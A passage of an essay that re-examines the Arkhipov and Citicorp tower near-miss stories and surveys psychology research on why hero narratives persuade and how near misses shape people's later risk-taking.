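Most people who know Arkhipov's story picture an argument deep under water, with American depth charges exploding around the submarine. In this version, three officers have to agree before the submarine can fire its nuclear torpedo. Captain Valentin Savitsky and the political officer say yes, and Arkhipov says no.

The National Security Archive (2022), a research organisation at George Washington University, published a rather different account and the first English translation of Arkhipov's only known public statement about that night. On 27 October 1962 the submarine, B-59, had to surface to charge its batteries. Savitsky and Arkhipov went up to the conning tower, the raised structure above the hull. American planes with powerful searchlights flew 20 to 30 metres above them and fired their cannon, while destroyers cut across the submarine's path.

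Savitsky, shocked and dazzled, thought that war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He tried to go below, but the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairs. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations, and the next day it dived and got away.

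Nobody votes in this account, and the Archive does not mention a rule requiring three officers to agree. Such a rule may have existed, but Savitsky's order did not get far enough for it to apply.

The evidence for the scene on the tower is thin. Savitsky had died by the time the story became public. Arkhipov was there but did not describe his part in it. The version with the blocked stairs comes from Ryurik Ketov, who gave it to the Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012, nearly fifty years after the event. Ketov commanded another submarine in the same brigade, so he must have heard it from somebody else.

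Three men who served on B-59 also left accounts: Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team; Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded a torpedo unit; and Viktor Mikhailov, who headed the navigators. According to the Archive, their accounts support the claim that Savitsky ordered the dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but none of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Unlike Ketov, Orlov says Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the torpedo while the submarine was still under water, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. The story of the three-man vote may have grown out of that consultation.

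Arkhipov spoke at a conference in Moscow in October 1997. He was annoyed by a newspaper article based on Orlov's memories and saw it as part of a campaign to defame Soviet commanders. He described the planes, the searchlights and a captain who "could not even understand what was happening". He said the commander could have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, and once they were under water nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or around it. He did not say that Savitsky had given such an order. In his telling, after a couple of minutes it "became clear" that the plane had fired past them.

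The National Security Archive takes this as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. That is reasonable, since it would be a strange hypothetical to raise for no reason. Arkhipov also had motives for leaving things out. The commanders had kept quiet about B-59 since December 1962, when they drafted a report for Moscow that mentioned no incident on board. But Arkhipov's silence about his own role is weak evidence that he had one. His admirers honour him for what he said to Savitsky, but any particular account of what he said has less support than the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo.

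But the danger may have been greater than in Petrov's case. As Podvig explains, Soviet submarine crews took custody of their nuclear torpedoes when they went to sea, and Soviet weapons did not yet have built-in locks. Crews needed authorisation from the high command to use the torpedoes, but apparently no device would have stopped a captain who believed the war had already started.

Even so, the claim that Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war "single-handedly" assumes that, without him, the crew would have dived, prepared the torpedo and fired it, and that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons of its own. If Ketov is right about the stairs, the signalling officer deserves some credit too.

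### LeMessurier's secret

The story of the Citicorp tower is easier to check than the other two because the main people involved left letters, lectures and calculations. In the popular version, LeMessurier found a fatal flaw in his own building and admitted it. PBS's *Citicorp Headquarters* praises his "courageous honesty" and presents the case as a textbook example of how to respond to a potential disaster.

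LeMessurier did act quickly. Morgenstern describes him considering silence, and even suicide, at the end of July 1978. On 31 July he contacted the architect's lawyer and his own insurers. Two days later he told the bank, and on 8 August he explained the problem to ten city officials and told them that his own firm had failed to notice it. They praised his candour, and Morgenstern concluded that the crisis had produced "heroes, but no villains". When Hurricane Ella headed for New York on 1 September, welders had already fixed the most critical joints, and LeMessurier believed that the tower could survive a once-in-200-years storm if its motion damper kept working. The hurricane was therefore less of a threat than its place in the story suggests.

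People who worked in the tower or lived near it might not agree. In a 2002 critique, *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case*, the architect Eugene Kremer pointed out that officials had secretly prepared to evacuate 156 city blocks. He also cited a Red Cross estimate that a collapse could kill up to 200,000 people. Officials planned to tell the public only if a dangerous storm was approaching.

LeMessurier also helped the bank with the cover story for its reassuring press release. A wind-tunnel expert had told him that winds in New York might be slightly stronger than predicted in 1973, and he passed this on to the bank as a possible explanation for the repairs. That August he also told a trade magazine that the tower had well over the structural support it required. He later defended such statements at MIT as "white lies" that had spared people needless terror.

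This defence has some merit, because a panic in Midtown Manhattan could have hurt people, and the evacuation plan did offer some protection. But the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a very similar case in 1998 and rejected the argument. The board accepted that engineers may consider the risk of panic, but did not think they could withhold critical information for a significant length of time from thousands of people in danger. The society's code also requires engineers to make truthful public statements.

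LeMessurier kept the lesson from other engineers too. In April 1995, less than two months before Morgenstern's article came out, he presented a paper on his forty years of wind engineering that discussed the Citicorp tower at length but left out the crisis. More disturbingly, Kremer reports that LeMessurier told an MIT audience he knew of another important building, about fifty storeys tall, that was likely to collapse, and said he would not name it. If he meant this, he was no longer disclosing structural dangers, which is what had made him famous.

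Some of LeMessurier's colleagues disputed his account of how the problem arose. Robert McNamara, who managed the project at the firm's main office, told Kremer that he had discussed the switch from welds to bolts with LeMessurier before they approved it, but LeMessurier said he had learned of it only in 1978. McNamara also said LeMessurier had considered diagonal winds early in the design and decided they were not the critical case. A later book by Michael Greenburg, *The Great Miscalculation*, draws on a private file of LeMessurier's and on Morgenstern's notes. ENR's reviewer thought the book took away some but not all of LeMessurier's credit for confessing.

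Even the identity of the student who prompted the discovery is uncertain. Morgenstern describes an unnamed young man. Many people later identified the student as Diane Hartley, who was writing a Princeton thesis on the tower, but she seems to have spoken to a junior engineer rather than LeMessurier. In 2022, Lee DeCarolis said he had made the call.

### Was the tower in danger?

LeMessurier found that diagonal winds put more strain on the Citicorp tower than winds that hit a face squarely. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later studied a similar building to demonstrate a newer way of calculating wind loads, and found that diagonal winds put less strain on it (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019, *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*).

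They used measurements from a wind-tunnel model with 500 pressure sensors, each taking 1,000 readings a second for 30 seconds, to calculate the load on the structure at every instant. The largest overturning moment, the turning effect that tends to tip a building over, was about a third lower in a diagonal wind than in a face wind. The most heavily loaded of the diagonal braces they checked reached 82 per cent of its safe capacity in a face wind and 61 per cent in a diagonal wind.

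Simple addition gives LeMessurier's figure of 40 per cent more strain in some braces. We can treat a diagonal wind as two winds at right angles, each about 71 per cent as strong. If both strain the same brace, it carries 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.4, times the load from an equally strong wind blowing straight at one face.

This sum treats the wind as a steady push, but real winds gust, and the loads from the two directions do not peak together. It also leaves out the side-to-side rocking that occurs when wind hits a flat face and swirls of air peel away from the sides of the building. In the NIST calculations, this rocking produced a larger peak overturning moment than the direct push of the wind, and it was only about half as strong when the wind was diagonal.

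In NIST's *Blown Away*, an article for general readers, one of the researchers concluded that if the tower's designers had made it safe in face winds, it would also have been safe in diagonal ones, whether it was bolted or welded, and the repairs would have been unnecessary. The technical paper was more cautious and asked only for somebody to re-examine the case. The researchers did not have the tower's original wind-tunnel data or a complete set of blueprints, so they had to choose the sizes of the steel members themselves. They modelled the tower as a plain square block in open country, without its sloping top or its neighbours in Manhattan.

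The following year one of them, Dat Duthinh, did so in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, using the 1975 wind-tunnel report and a lecture that LeMessurier gave at MIT. The original tests had included the surrounding buildings, and they too had shown larger overturning moments from face winds. Duthinh thinks that LeMessurier treated a diagonal wind as two steady face winds, each at about full strength. That assumption doubles the load in some braces and cancels it out in others.

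Duthinh understood why LeMessurier had done this. The computers of the 1970s could not combine all the recorded forces moment by moment, so engineers needed a shortcut. Duthinh was still surprised, because LeMessurier had consulted Alan Davenport, a wind expert who had developed methods for handling this kind of randomness. Duthinh concluded that the load combinations that had caused alarm would be too rare to matter.

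He added that the current American standard applies winds from two directions at only 75 per cent of their full strength when they act together. This only partly supports his case, because a brace that both winds load equally would still carry one and a half times as much as it would in a wind on a single face. The measured pressures are stronger evidence that LeMessurier was mistaken.

If Duthinh is right, LeMessurier's estimate of a one-in-sixteen chance of disaster each year was much too high. But the NIST work does not prove that the tower was safe, because it compares diagonal winds with face winds and is reassuring only if the bolts were strong enough for face winds. LeMessurier had a separate reason to doubt that they were, because his team had left out a standard safety margin when designing the joints. Duthinh acknowledges that the doubled stresses were the main reason for the repairs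 but not the only one. Neither NIST study tests the strength of the bolts that were in the building.

### Does it matter if the story is a symbol?

People who love these stories could reply that the details don't matter. To someone who lights a candle on Petrov Day, Petrov stands for the fact that countries have trusted their survival to machines that make mistakes and to tired people who have to notice them. A version that explained the preliminary command would be more accurate, but few people would retell it. We also don't need to know exactly what Arkhipov said on the tower to admire someone who stays calm when his captain thinks war has begun.

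This is a good defence of the ceremonies and perhaps of the prizes. It works less well when people use the stories as evidence. It doesn't matter whether the robbery in the parable of the Good Samaritan took place, because people don't use the parable to work out how common robbery was. But they do cite Petrov and Arkhipov to show that nuclear war has almost happened, and sometimes to argue that it is likely. Someone who argues this way needs the facts to be right, and can't answer a historian's objections by saying the story is symbolic.

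Mistakes in the stories can also lead to bad advice. If Petrov alone prevented a war, as the popular version has it, we should look for more people like him. But if the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions gave much of the protection, it matters a great deal whether Russia still follows that practice, and someone who knows only the popular version would have no reason to ask.

After correction, the three claims that these stories usually carry hold up unevenly.

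| | Was the danger real? | Did one person decide the outcome? | Should others act the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Yes, but probably smaller than in the popular version | Probably not | Yes |
| Arkhipov | Probably, though the evidence is second-hand | Possibly | Yes, if Ketov's account is roughly right |
| LeMessurier | Doubtful for diagonal winds, unsettled for the bolts | He started the repairs, but they may not have been needed | Yes for admitting the error, no for misleading the public |

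The claim that one person decided the outcome is the least well supported part of these stories, and the advice to imitate that person is the best supported. In two of the cases, the corrected story is more useful to someone who wants to learn from it. According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov's centre had the job of validating satellite alarms before passing them on. On that account, he was doing his job well when he checked the evidence and reported his doubts, though people often describe him as having disobeyed orders. Most people who run dangerous systems could do the same without disobeying anyone. Similarly, very few will ever hold one of three votes on a nuclear launch, but many could notice that a colleague has misread a situation and talk to him before he acts.

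LeMessurier's case is different because his conduct was mixed. We should not think less of him for ordering the repairs, even if they later turned out to be unnecessary. That would be outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. He had calculations that showed a serious danger, a leading wind expert had told him the stresses could be even worse than he thought, and he expected the confession to ruin him. Someone who finds an error like that in their own work should do what he did in the first week of August 1978, up to the point where he helped the bank with its cover story.

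## Why does a story about one person persuade?

Podvig's account of the Soviet chain of command is better history than the popular story about Petrov, but far more people remember the popular story. Psychologists have several explanations for why people remember such stories and are persuaded by them. Readers may become absorbed in the story, side with the main character, recall the events easily, remember them for longer than statistics, or give one person too much credit for what happened. Researchers have tested each explanation, mostly with stories about murders, restaurants and companies rather than nuclear officers.

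### Absorption

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes it as a state in which a reader's attention, mental images and feelings are all focused on the events of the story. Green and Brock thought an absorbed reader would have less attention left for doubting the story.

In three experiments by Green and Brock, students read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers tended to think such violence was more common. When one group was asked to circle anything that seemed false, the more absorbed readers made about four circles on average and the less absorbed made more than ten. But these results don't prove that absorption changed readers' beliefs, because something else about the absorbed readers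 could explain both results.

In a fourth experiment, Green and Brock tried to change how absorbed people were in a story. In the story, a boy and his dog are starving on an iceberg, and neither can bring himself to kill the other. Some students read it as they would for pleasure, while others had to look for words too hard for a fourth grader. The students looking for hard words were less absorbed, liked the dog less, and agreed less with statements about loyalty and friendship that fitted the story. Their agreement averaged 4.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.86 for students who read normally and 4.50 for people who had not read the story.

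A fifth of a point is a small difference, and the word hunt may have affected more than absorption. The students who did it remembered slightly less of the story, and when Green and Brock adjusted for that, the difference in beliefs was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Still, the experiment is some evidence that absorption matters. If it does, people absorbed in the story at a Petrov Day ceremony are less likely to notice that Petrov did not rely "solely" on the number of missiles.

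### Taking a character's side

Identification means seeing events from a character's point of view and sharing that character's goals while the story lasts. Researchers can test its effect by keeping the events the same and changing the point of view. Anneke de Graaf and colleagues did this in 2012 with a story about two characters who wanted opposite things. Readers identified more with the character whose point of view the story took, and their attitudes moved towards that character's.

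A writer may not need to give a person's inner view to persuade readers. In *The Persuasive Effect of Journalistic Storytelling*, Oschatz and colleagues ran two field experiments with 389 people in total, using three versions of a news article. One version featured no individual, one portrayed a person from the outside, and one gave the person's inner view. Readers became more involved with both versions that featured a person than with the one that didn't, and readers who were more involved agreed more with the article's message.

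Almost every version of the Petrov story is told from his point of view. A writer could instead tell it from the point of view of the duty officer at the General Staff, who receives an automatic alarm and then a report from the satellite centre that the alarm is false. Readers of that version would probably think more about how to weigh conflicting reports and less about whether to trust their gut.

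### What comes easily to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named it, tested it in 1973 by playing recorded lists of names to people. A list might contain nineteen very famous women and twenty less famous men. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

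These listeners may have recalled more of the famous names, so the experiment doesn't separate how many examples people recall from how easily they recall them. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people for either six or twelve examples of times they had been assertive. Those who gave twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive than those who gave six, presumably because the last few examples were hard to recall.

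Someone who knows the stories of Petrov and Arkhipov can easily imagine an accidental nuclear war, and may therefore think one more likely. But judging risk by what comes easily to mind can also make people underestimate how often things go wrong. Hardly anybody can name the Soviet false alarms of January 1978 and March 1979, which have no famous hero. Someone who estimates how common false alarms were from the ones they remember will probably count only Petrov's.

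### What people remember the next day

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, compared how quickly stories and statistics lose their influence. They asked nearly a thousand people to guess how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. For one product, participants saw a statistic, such as "4 of 13 reviews were positive." For another, they saw a single review with a story, such as one about a diner who got stale fish and a rude waiter, and for a third they saw no information. Participants guessed immediately and again a day later.

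At first the statistics moved people's guesses by 20.6 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 18.3 points for the stories. Both shifts were close to what the numerical evidence justified. A day later, the effect had shrunk to 5.6 points for the statistics and 12.3 for the stories. Graeber and colleagues also found that when people had read a story, 61 per cent correctly recalled both that it was a story and whether it was favourable. Only 27 per cent did the same for statistics. Among people who remembered correctly, stories had almost no advantage over statistics.

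So people judged the evidence sensibly when they received it but erred later, as they forgot the better evidence. Graeber and colleagues traced the forgetting mostly to confusion between similar memories. One set of review counts looks much like another, and the gap between stories and statistics grew when people had to keep track of more products. Stories that resembled each other also faded faster. Petrov and Arkhipov are presumably easy to mix up for the same reason, since both were Soviet officers who stayed calm and did not start a war.

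The pattern should worry anyone who teaches safety, even though restaurant reviews are very different from nuclear war. An engineer who hears a lecture with one dramatic near miss and a table of accident rates may forget the table by the next day.

### Credit for the person in charge

James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich argued in 1985 that people romanticise leadership, attributing what happens to an organisation to its leader even when they have little evidence that the leader made the difference. In some of their experiments, people who read about a company's performance held its leader more responsible when the results were extreme, whether good or bad, than when they were moderate.

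Few outcomes are more extreme than an averted nuclear war. If people treat such events the way they treat company results, they will want to credit somebody, and Petrov is the person they have heard of. This might explain why the claim that one person decided the outcome persists, although it is usually the weakest part of the story. People seem to infer a leader's importance partly from the size of the outcome, which is a poor guide to who caused it. The experiments don't prove that leaders are unimportant, and a leader can make a large difference.

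### How large are the effects?

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, pooled dozens of studies to test whether stories move people towards their message. They expressed the effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 if the story makes no difference and 1 if it accounts for all the differences between people. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* applied the same kind of analysis to health messages.

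The last column of this table turns each correlation into something easier to picture. If we pick one person at random who received the story and one who did not, it gives the chance that the person who received it is closer to the story's message. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent. (The conversion assumes groups of equal size and answers that follow a bell curve.)

| What researchers measured | Studies | Participants | r | Chance |
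|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs (Braddock and Dillard) | 37 | 7,376 | .17 | 60% |
| Attitudes (Braddock and Dillard) | 40 | 7,132 | .19 | 61% |
| Intentions (Braddock and Dillard) | 28 | 5,211 | .17 | 60% |
| Behaviour (Braddock and Dillard) | 5 | 978 | .23 | 63% |
| Persuasion by health stories | 25 | 9,330 | .063 | 54% |

These effects are small. They could matter in a campaign that reaches millions, but most individuals would change very little. The effect on behaviour is the largest, but Braddock and Dillard based that figure on only five studies. In the health studies, audio and video stories had a detectable effect and printed ones did not, so a pamphlet about Petrov may do little to change minds.

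Researchers who pooled 14 studies found that a single story influenced attitudes and intentions more than a message without a story, both immediately and after a delay. After a delay, it also influenced behaviour more. But the two kinds of message did not differ in their effect on beliefs. An estimate of risk is a belief, so a story may be better than a report at making people want to do something about nuclear weapons without being any better at changing how likely they think a war is.

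Whether statistics or stories persuade more also depends on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, another meta-analysis, reports that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, which it treats as mainly a matter of thinking, while stories had more influence on intentions, which it connects more with feeling. Traci Freling and colleagues, who pooled 61 studies in 2020, found that statistics persuaded people more when the subject did not engage their emotions much, but anecdotes persuaded them more when it involved a severe threat, their health or themselves. Catastrophic technology is a severe threat, though the studies were mostly about more ordinary ones.

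Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, looked across 30 such reviews and found that stories generally had an advantage, but that the evidence was mixed when researchers compared them with statistics. People remember stories for longer, and stories do well when feelings are strong, but a statistic that people have just read and understood can change their beliefs at least as much.

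### Do people respond to heroes as they do to victims?

The best-known evidence that a story about one person persuades is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to one particular person than to a larger number of people known only as a statistic. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people five dollars for filling in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to charity. In one experiment, people who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14.

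This result has not held up well. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 tests of the effect in 2016 and found a correlation of only .05. The effect was stronger for a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for her situation. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with Rokia on about a thousand people and found essentially no difference. Researchers also failed to reproduce the result of an Israeli experiment in which one sick child had attracted more money than a group of eight. The effect may exist in some circumstances, but it is too weak and unreliable to support broad claims about how the mind works.

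Even a strong effect for victims would not necessarily apply to heroes. We can respond to Rokia's story by sending her food, but to Petrov's by taking a danger seriously or behaving well ourselves. People who admire him may also feel elevation, the warm, uplifted feeling of seeing someone act with unusual goodness, which is quite different from pity. A fair test, which the donation experiments did not run, would compare a story about one officer who caught a false alarm with an account of fifty operators who caught fifty.

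Some heroes are also victims. When Yudkowsky wrote about Petrov in 2007, he mentioned Petrov's $200 pension, and Robin Hanson asked how to send him money. We would expect that response to an identifiable victim, but we can infer little from it about whether the post changed anyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

### Why a good story can be a bad guide

A story becomes more convincing as it gains detail, but each detail makes it less likely to be exactly right. The probability that events A and B both happen cannot be higher than the probability that A happens, because A happens whenever both do. Suppose a story about a future disaster has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. A reader who finds every step plausible could easily think the whole story likely.

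Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this mistake in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The forecasters gave the longer version an average of about 0.5 per cent and the shorter one 0.14 per cent, although the shorter one includes a suspension for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to believe.

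The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone may correctly decide that a detailed scenario is far-fetched and then dismiss the general danger, which could come about in many other ways. The details of a true story don't cause this problem when the subject is the past, because the events have already happened. They can cause it when people expect the next crisis to look like the last one, with a siren, five missiles and a sceptical lieutenant colonel.

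Fiction adds another difficulty. In October 2007, a few weeks after he proposed Petrov Day, Yudkowsky warned against treating fiction as evidence. He had noticed that people often began discussions of AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They reasoned as though the films' events had happened once and might happen again, even though they did not think the films were prophecies. Even an unusual historical case actually happened, whereas an author chooses events because they make a good story. We can therefore learn almost nothing from films about how often such events happen in life.

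Experiments give some support to this worry. Green and Brock told some readers that a story was fact and others that it was fiction, and the label made little difference to how absorbed readers were or what they believed. In the iceberg experiment, students had to say whether the story was fact or fiction before they started reading, and most still knew afterwards. But that experiment measured beliefs about loyalty and friendship, which a made-up story can reasonably affect. The murder story is a better test because it bears on how often people are stabbed, which is a question of fact. Its readers also generally responded in much the same way whichever label they were given, though many forgot the label.

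Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, ran a stricter test. They asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts rated a company positively. Each person saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a story, which was a short passage praising or criticising the company. People then learned whether the information was about this company or a different one. If it was about a different company, it was worthless and they should have returned to 50 per cent. Instead, their estimates stayed an average of 1.3 percentage points from 50, in the direction of the recommendation, when they had seen it alone, and 4.2 points when it came with a story.

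In another experiment, Musolff and colleagues told people beforehand that the information was irrelevant, and the stories still moved them by 3.5 points. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. People were also more confident in their estimates after a false story, although those estimates were further from the correct answer. But when the researchers rewrote the stories in neutral language, the difference from a bare recommendation was too small to distinguish from chance, so the praise and blame seem to have persuaded people more than the detail did.

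The difference was only a few percentage points, and nobody in the experiment cared about the companies. Stories about heroes, however, are full of praise, so a reader who learns that Soviet commanders would probably have waited for confirmation may accept the correction and still feel that Petrov alone prevented a war.

### Numbers that nobody feels

People who tell these stories can reasonably reply that statistics have failed too. A person who reads that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people may understand the sentence and feel nothing. Psychologists call this psychic numbing, the weakening of emotional response as the number of victims grows. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

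*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports similar numbing to the loss of human lives. The researchers asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States would win. Participants could choose to continue the war or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. In one version the bomb reduced American military deaths from 8,000 to none, and in another from 20,000 to 12,000. The bomb saved 8,000 soldiers in both versions, but fewer people supported using it when 12,000 others would still die.

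If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, reducing deaths from 8,000 to zero would remove about 89 units of concern, while reducing them from 20,000 to 12,000 would remove only about 32, even though both save 8,000 lives. The square root is just an illustration, and people may also place a special value on getting losses down to zero. Many participants supported killing 2 million civilians even when this would save only 100 American soldiers. Numbing to large numbers probably contributed, but so did caring more about their own side.

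This is a good argument for using stories to get people's attention. If people hardly react to a danger, a story that makes them feel it could bring their concern closer to what the evidence supports. But the story doesn't contain the missing information about scale. A reader can feel Petrov's fear and remain as numb as before to the difference between 100,000 deaths and 2 million. A vivid story about a minor danger would also increase concern, so we need another way to find out which dangers deserve it.

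### Can a story carry a base rate?

A base rate is how often something happens in general, such as the share of warning alarms that turn out to be false. Giving the base rate along with a story may not correct the impression the story leaves. In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people a video interview with a man they presented as a prison guard, who came across as either humane or brutal. The interview changed what people thought of prison guards in general, even when the researchers had told them that this guard was highly unusual.

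Adding numbers can also weaken the emotional effect. In the experiment by Small and her colleagues, a third group read both Rokia's story and the statistics, and gave $1.43, much less than people who read only the story. The failed replication makes this result doubtful, but charities might still prefer to leave the numbers out. Someone who wants an audience to judge a danger accurately has less reason to omit them, because a weaker reaction may be the right one.

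The more promising approach is to make the numbers easier to picture. In a 2005 study, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues gave people the success rates of two heart disease treatments, along with accounts from individual patients, and asked them to choose between the treatments. The mix of successes and failures in the accounts strongly affected people's choices, even though they had been given the true rates. The accounts had much less influence when the researchers showed the rates as pictures of cured and uncured patients and quizzed people on the rates.

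Graeber and colleagues found something similar for memory. They asked some people who had received a statistic to imagine a typical review. This did not change their first guesses, but the statistic had more influence on them a day later. In this case, invented details helped people remember a true number.

Someone who tells the Petrov story could use the same method. Nobody can give an exact base rate for alarms like his, but a speaker could spend a minute describing a 1978 radar demonstration that set off an alarm about a Chinese missile attack. The audience would then remember a second false alarm, which other people in the system caught.

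## Do near misses make people more careful or less?

People who hear about the 1978 radar alarm as well as Petrov's might worry more, because Soviet warning systems failed more than once, or less, because somebody caught the mistake each time. Researchers have studied these two reactions for about twenty years, mostly in cases involving spacecraft, storms and aeroplanes. They have found that a near miss often reassures people, even when they know that only luck prevented a disaster.

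### The lucky project manager

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager named Chris. Chris, who is supervising the launch of an unmanned spacecraft, skips a peer review and doesn't investigate a possible design flaw because time is short. Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen retold the story in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article for *Harvard Business Review*.

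Each participant read one of three endings to the story. In the first, the spacecraft works and sends back its data. In the second, the flaw causes a problem soon after launch, but the sun happens to be at an angle that lets the craft keep transmitting. In the third, the flaw causes a problem, the sun is at an unlucky angle, and the craft is lost.

Both the students and the NASA staff rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and clearly lower after the failure.

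This is outcome bias, the same mistake as thinking less of LeMessurier because his repairs may have been unnecessary. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with stories about medical decisions. In one, a doctor had to decide whether to operate on a man with heart disease. The operation would probably lengthen his life, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. People thought better of the decision to operate when the man survived than when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

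Chris also made the same choices in all three versions, so someone who ignored luck would give the same rating each time, probably a poor one. People who read about the near miss or the failure learned that the flaw was real and that Chris had not looked into it. Those who read about the failure marked Chris down for this, but those who read about the near miss gave ratings similar to those from people who had no idea anything was wrong.

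Dillon and Tinsley think organisations lose a chance to learn when they treat managers this way. Somebody will ask why there was no peer review if the craft is lost, but if it survives because of the sun, the manager may be promoted and skip the next review. Pilots may make a similar mistake when they look back on their own flights. Dolan (2019) reports in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* on research that attributes this partly to outcome bias.

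### Driving into a sandstorm

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Students operated a simulated rover on Mars and decided each day whether to drive or stay put. On the second day, they learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 per cent likely and that driving through one had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Driving therefore carried about a 38 per cent chance of losing the rover (0.95 × 0.40).

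All the students saw the same failure figures, but Dillon and Tinsley also told one group about near misses, in which the rover had come through earlier sandstorms. According to the 2011 article, three-quarters of that group chose to drive the rover, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

Both groups of students said the chance of wheel failure was 40 per cent, but the group that knew about the earlier storms was more comfortable with it. Dillon and Tinsley considered the simplest explanation, that these students had learned something from the storms, and concluded that they had not necessarily lowered their estimate. Lowering it could be reasonable, because a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than its designers thought.

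Dillon and Tinsley therefore separate felt risk from calculated risk. We calculate risk by following rules, such as multiplying two probabilities, but we feel it through association. If earlier storms bring to mind a rover that drove on undamaged, a new storm seems less dangerous, even if we still accept the calculated risk.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that near misses changed the students' choices. Students may privately doubt a figure even as they repeat it to the researchers who have just given it to them. Some of those who drove could have thought the real risk was 20 per cent and still answered 40, because that was obviously the correct answer.

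Near misses may also make people less careful by making them more optimistic. In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some people about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm, then asked how they would respond to a new one. These people were more optimistic in general and took fewer precautions than others, but their willingness to take risks was no different.

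### The same storm, read two ways

Near misses don't always make people complacent. The effect depends on how people interpret the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguish between resilient near misses, which people see as disasters avoided and take as a sign of safety, and vulnerable near misses, which people see as disasters that almost happened.

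After a hurricane passes close to a town, a homeowner who finds the house untouched could easily decide that it can withstand hurricanes. But if a tree has crushed a neighbour's empty car, the homeowner may think instead about what would have happened to anyone sitting in it. In both cases, the house is undamaged and no better protected against the next storm.

Tinsley and colleagues tested the two readings with decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and running an oil rig threatened by a dangerous storm. The participants ranged from people with little knowledge of the hazard to people with expertise. In all three settings, people took more risks after a near miss that they read as resilient, but details that made them see how close they had come to disaster countered this effect.

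Dillon offers a possible explanation in *Close encounters*. Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, and she thinks near misses mainly change people's sense of how bad it would be. After a storm that did no damage, people picture an intact house when they hear the word "hurricane", but details of harm make them picture a crushed car. Two neighbours could therefore accept the same forecast of a 30 per cent chance of a direct hit, yet only one would prepare to leave.

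A vulnerable near miss may not make people more careful than no near miss would. In the 2015 experiment, people who had heard about a harmless storm took fewer precautions than both those who had heard about no storm and those who had heard about one that did visible harm. So the details of harm may mostly prevent false reassurance. If so, people who tell frightening stories about near misses may partly be counteracting reassurance that the stories themselves can cause.

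The effect of a near-miss story also depends on the reader. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of resilience or vulnerability. The answers helped to predict how people responded to a disaster scenario. The same story could therefore make some readers more careful and others less, and an average across all readers would hide this difference.

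Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from false reassurance. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts and members of the public behaved less protectively after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. But in AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, the risk communicator Peter Sandman says safety professionals are almost alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. These claims can both be true, since people whose job is to investigate near misses may heed them better than people with general expertise in risk.

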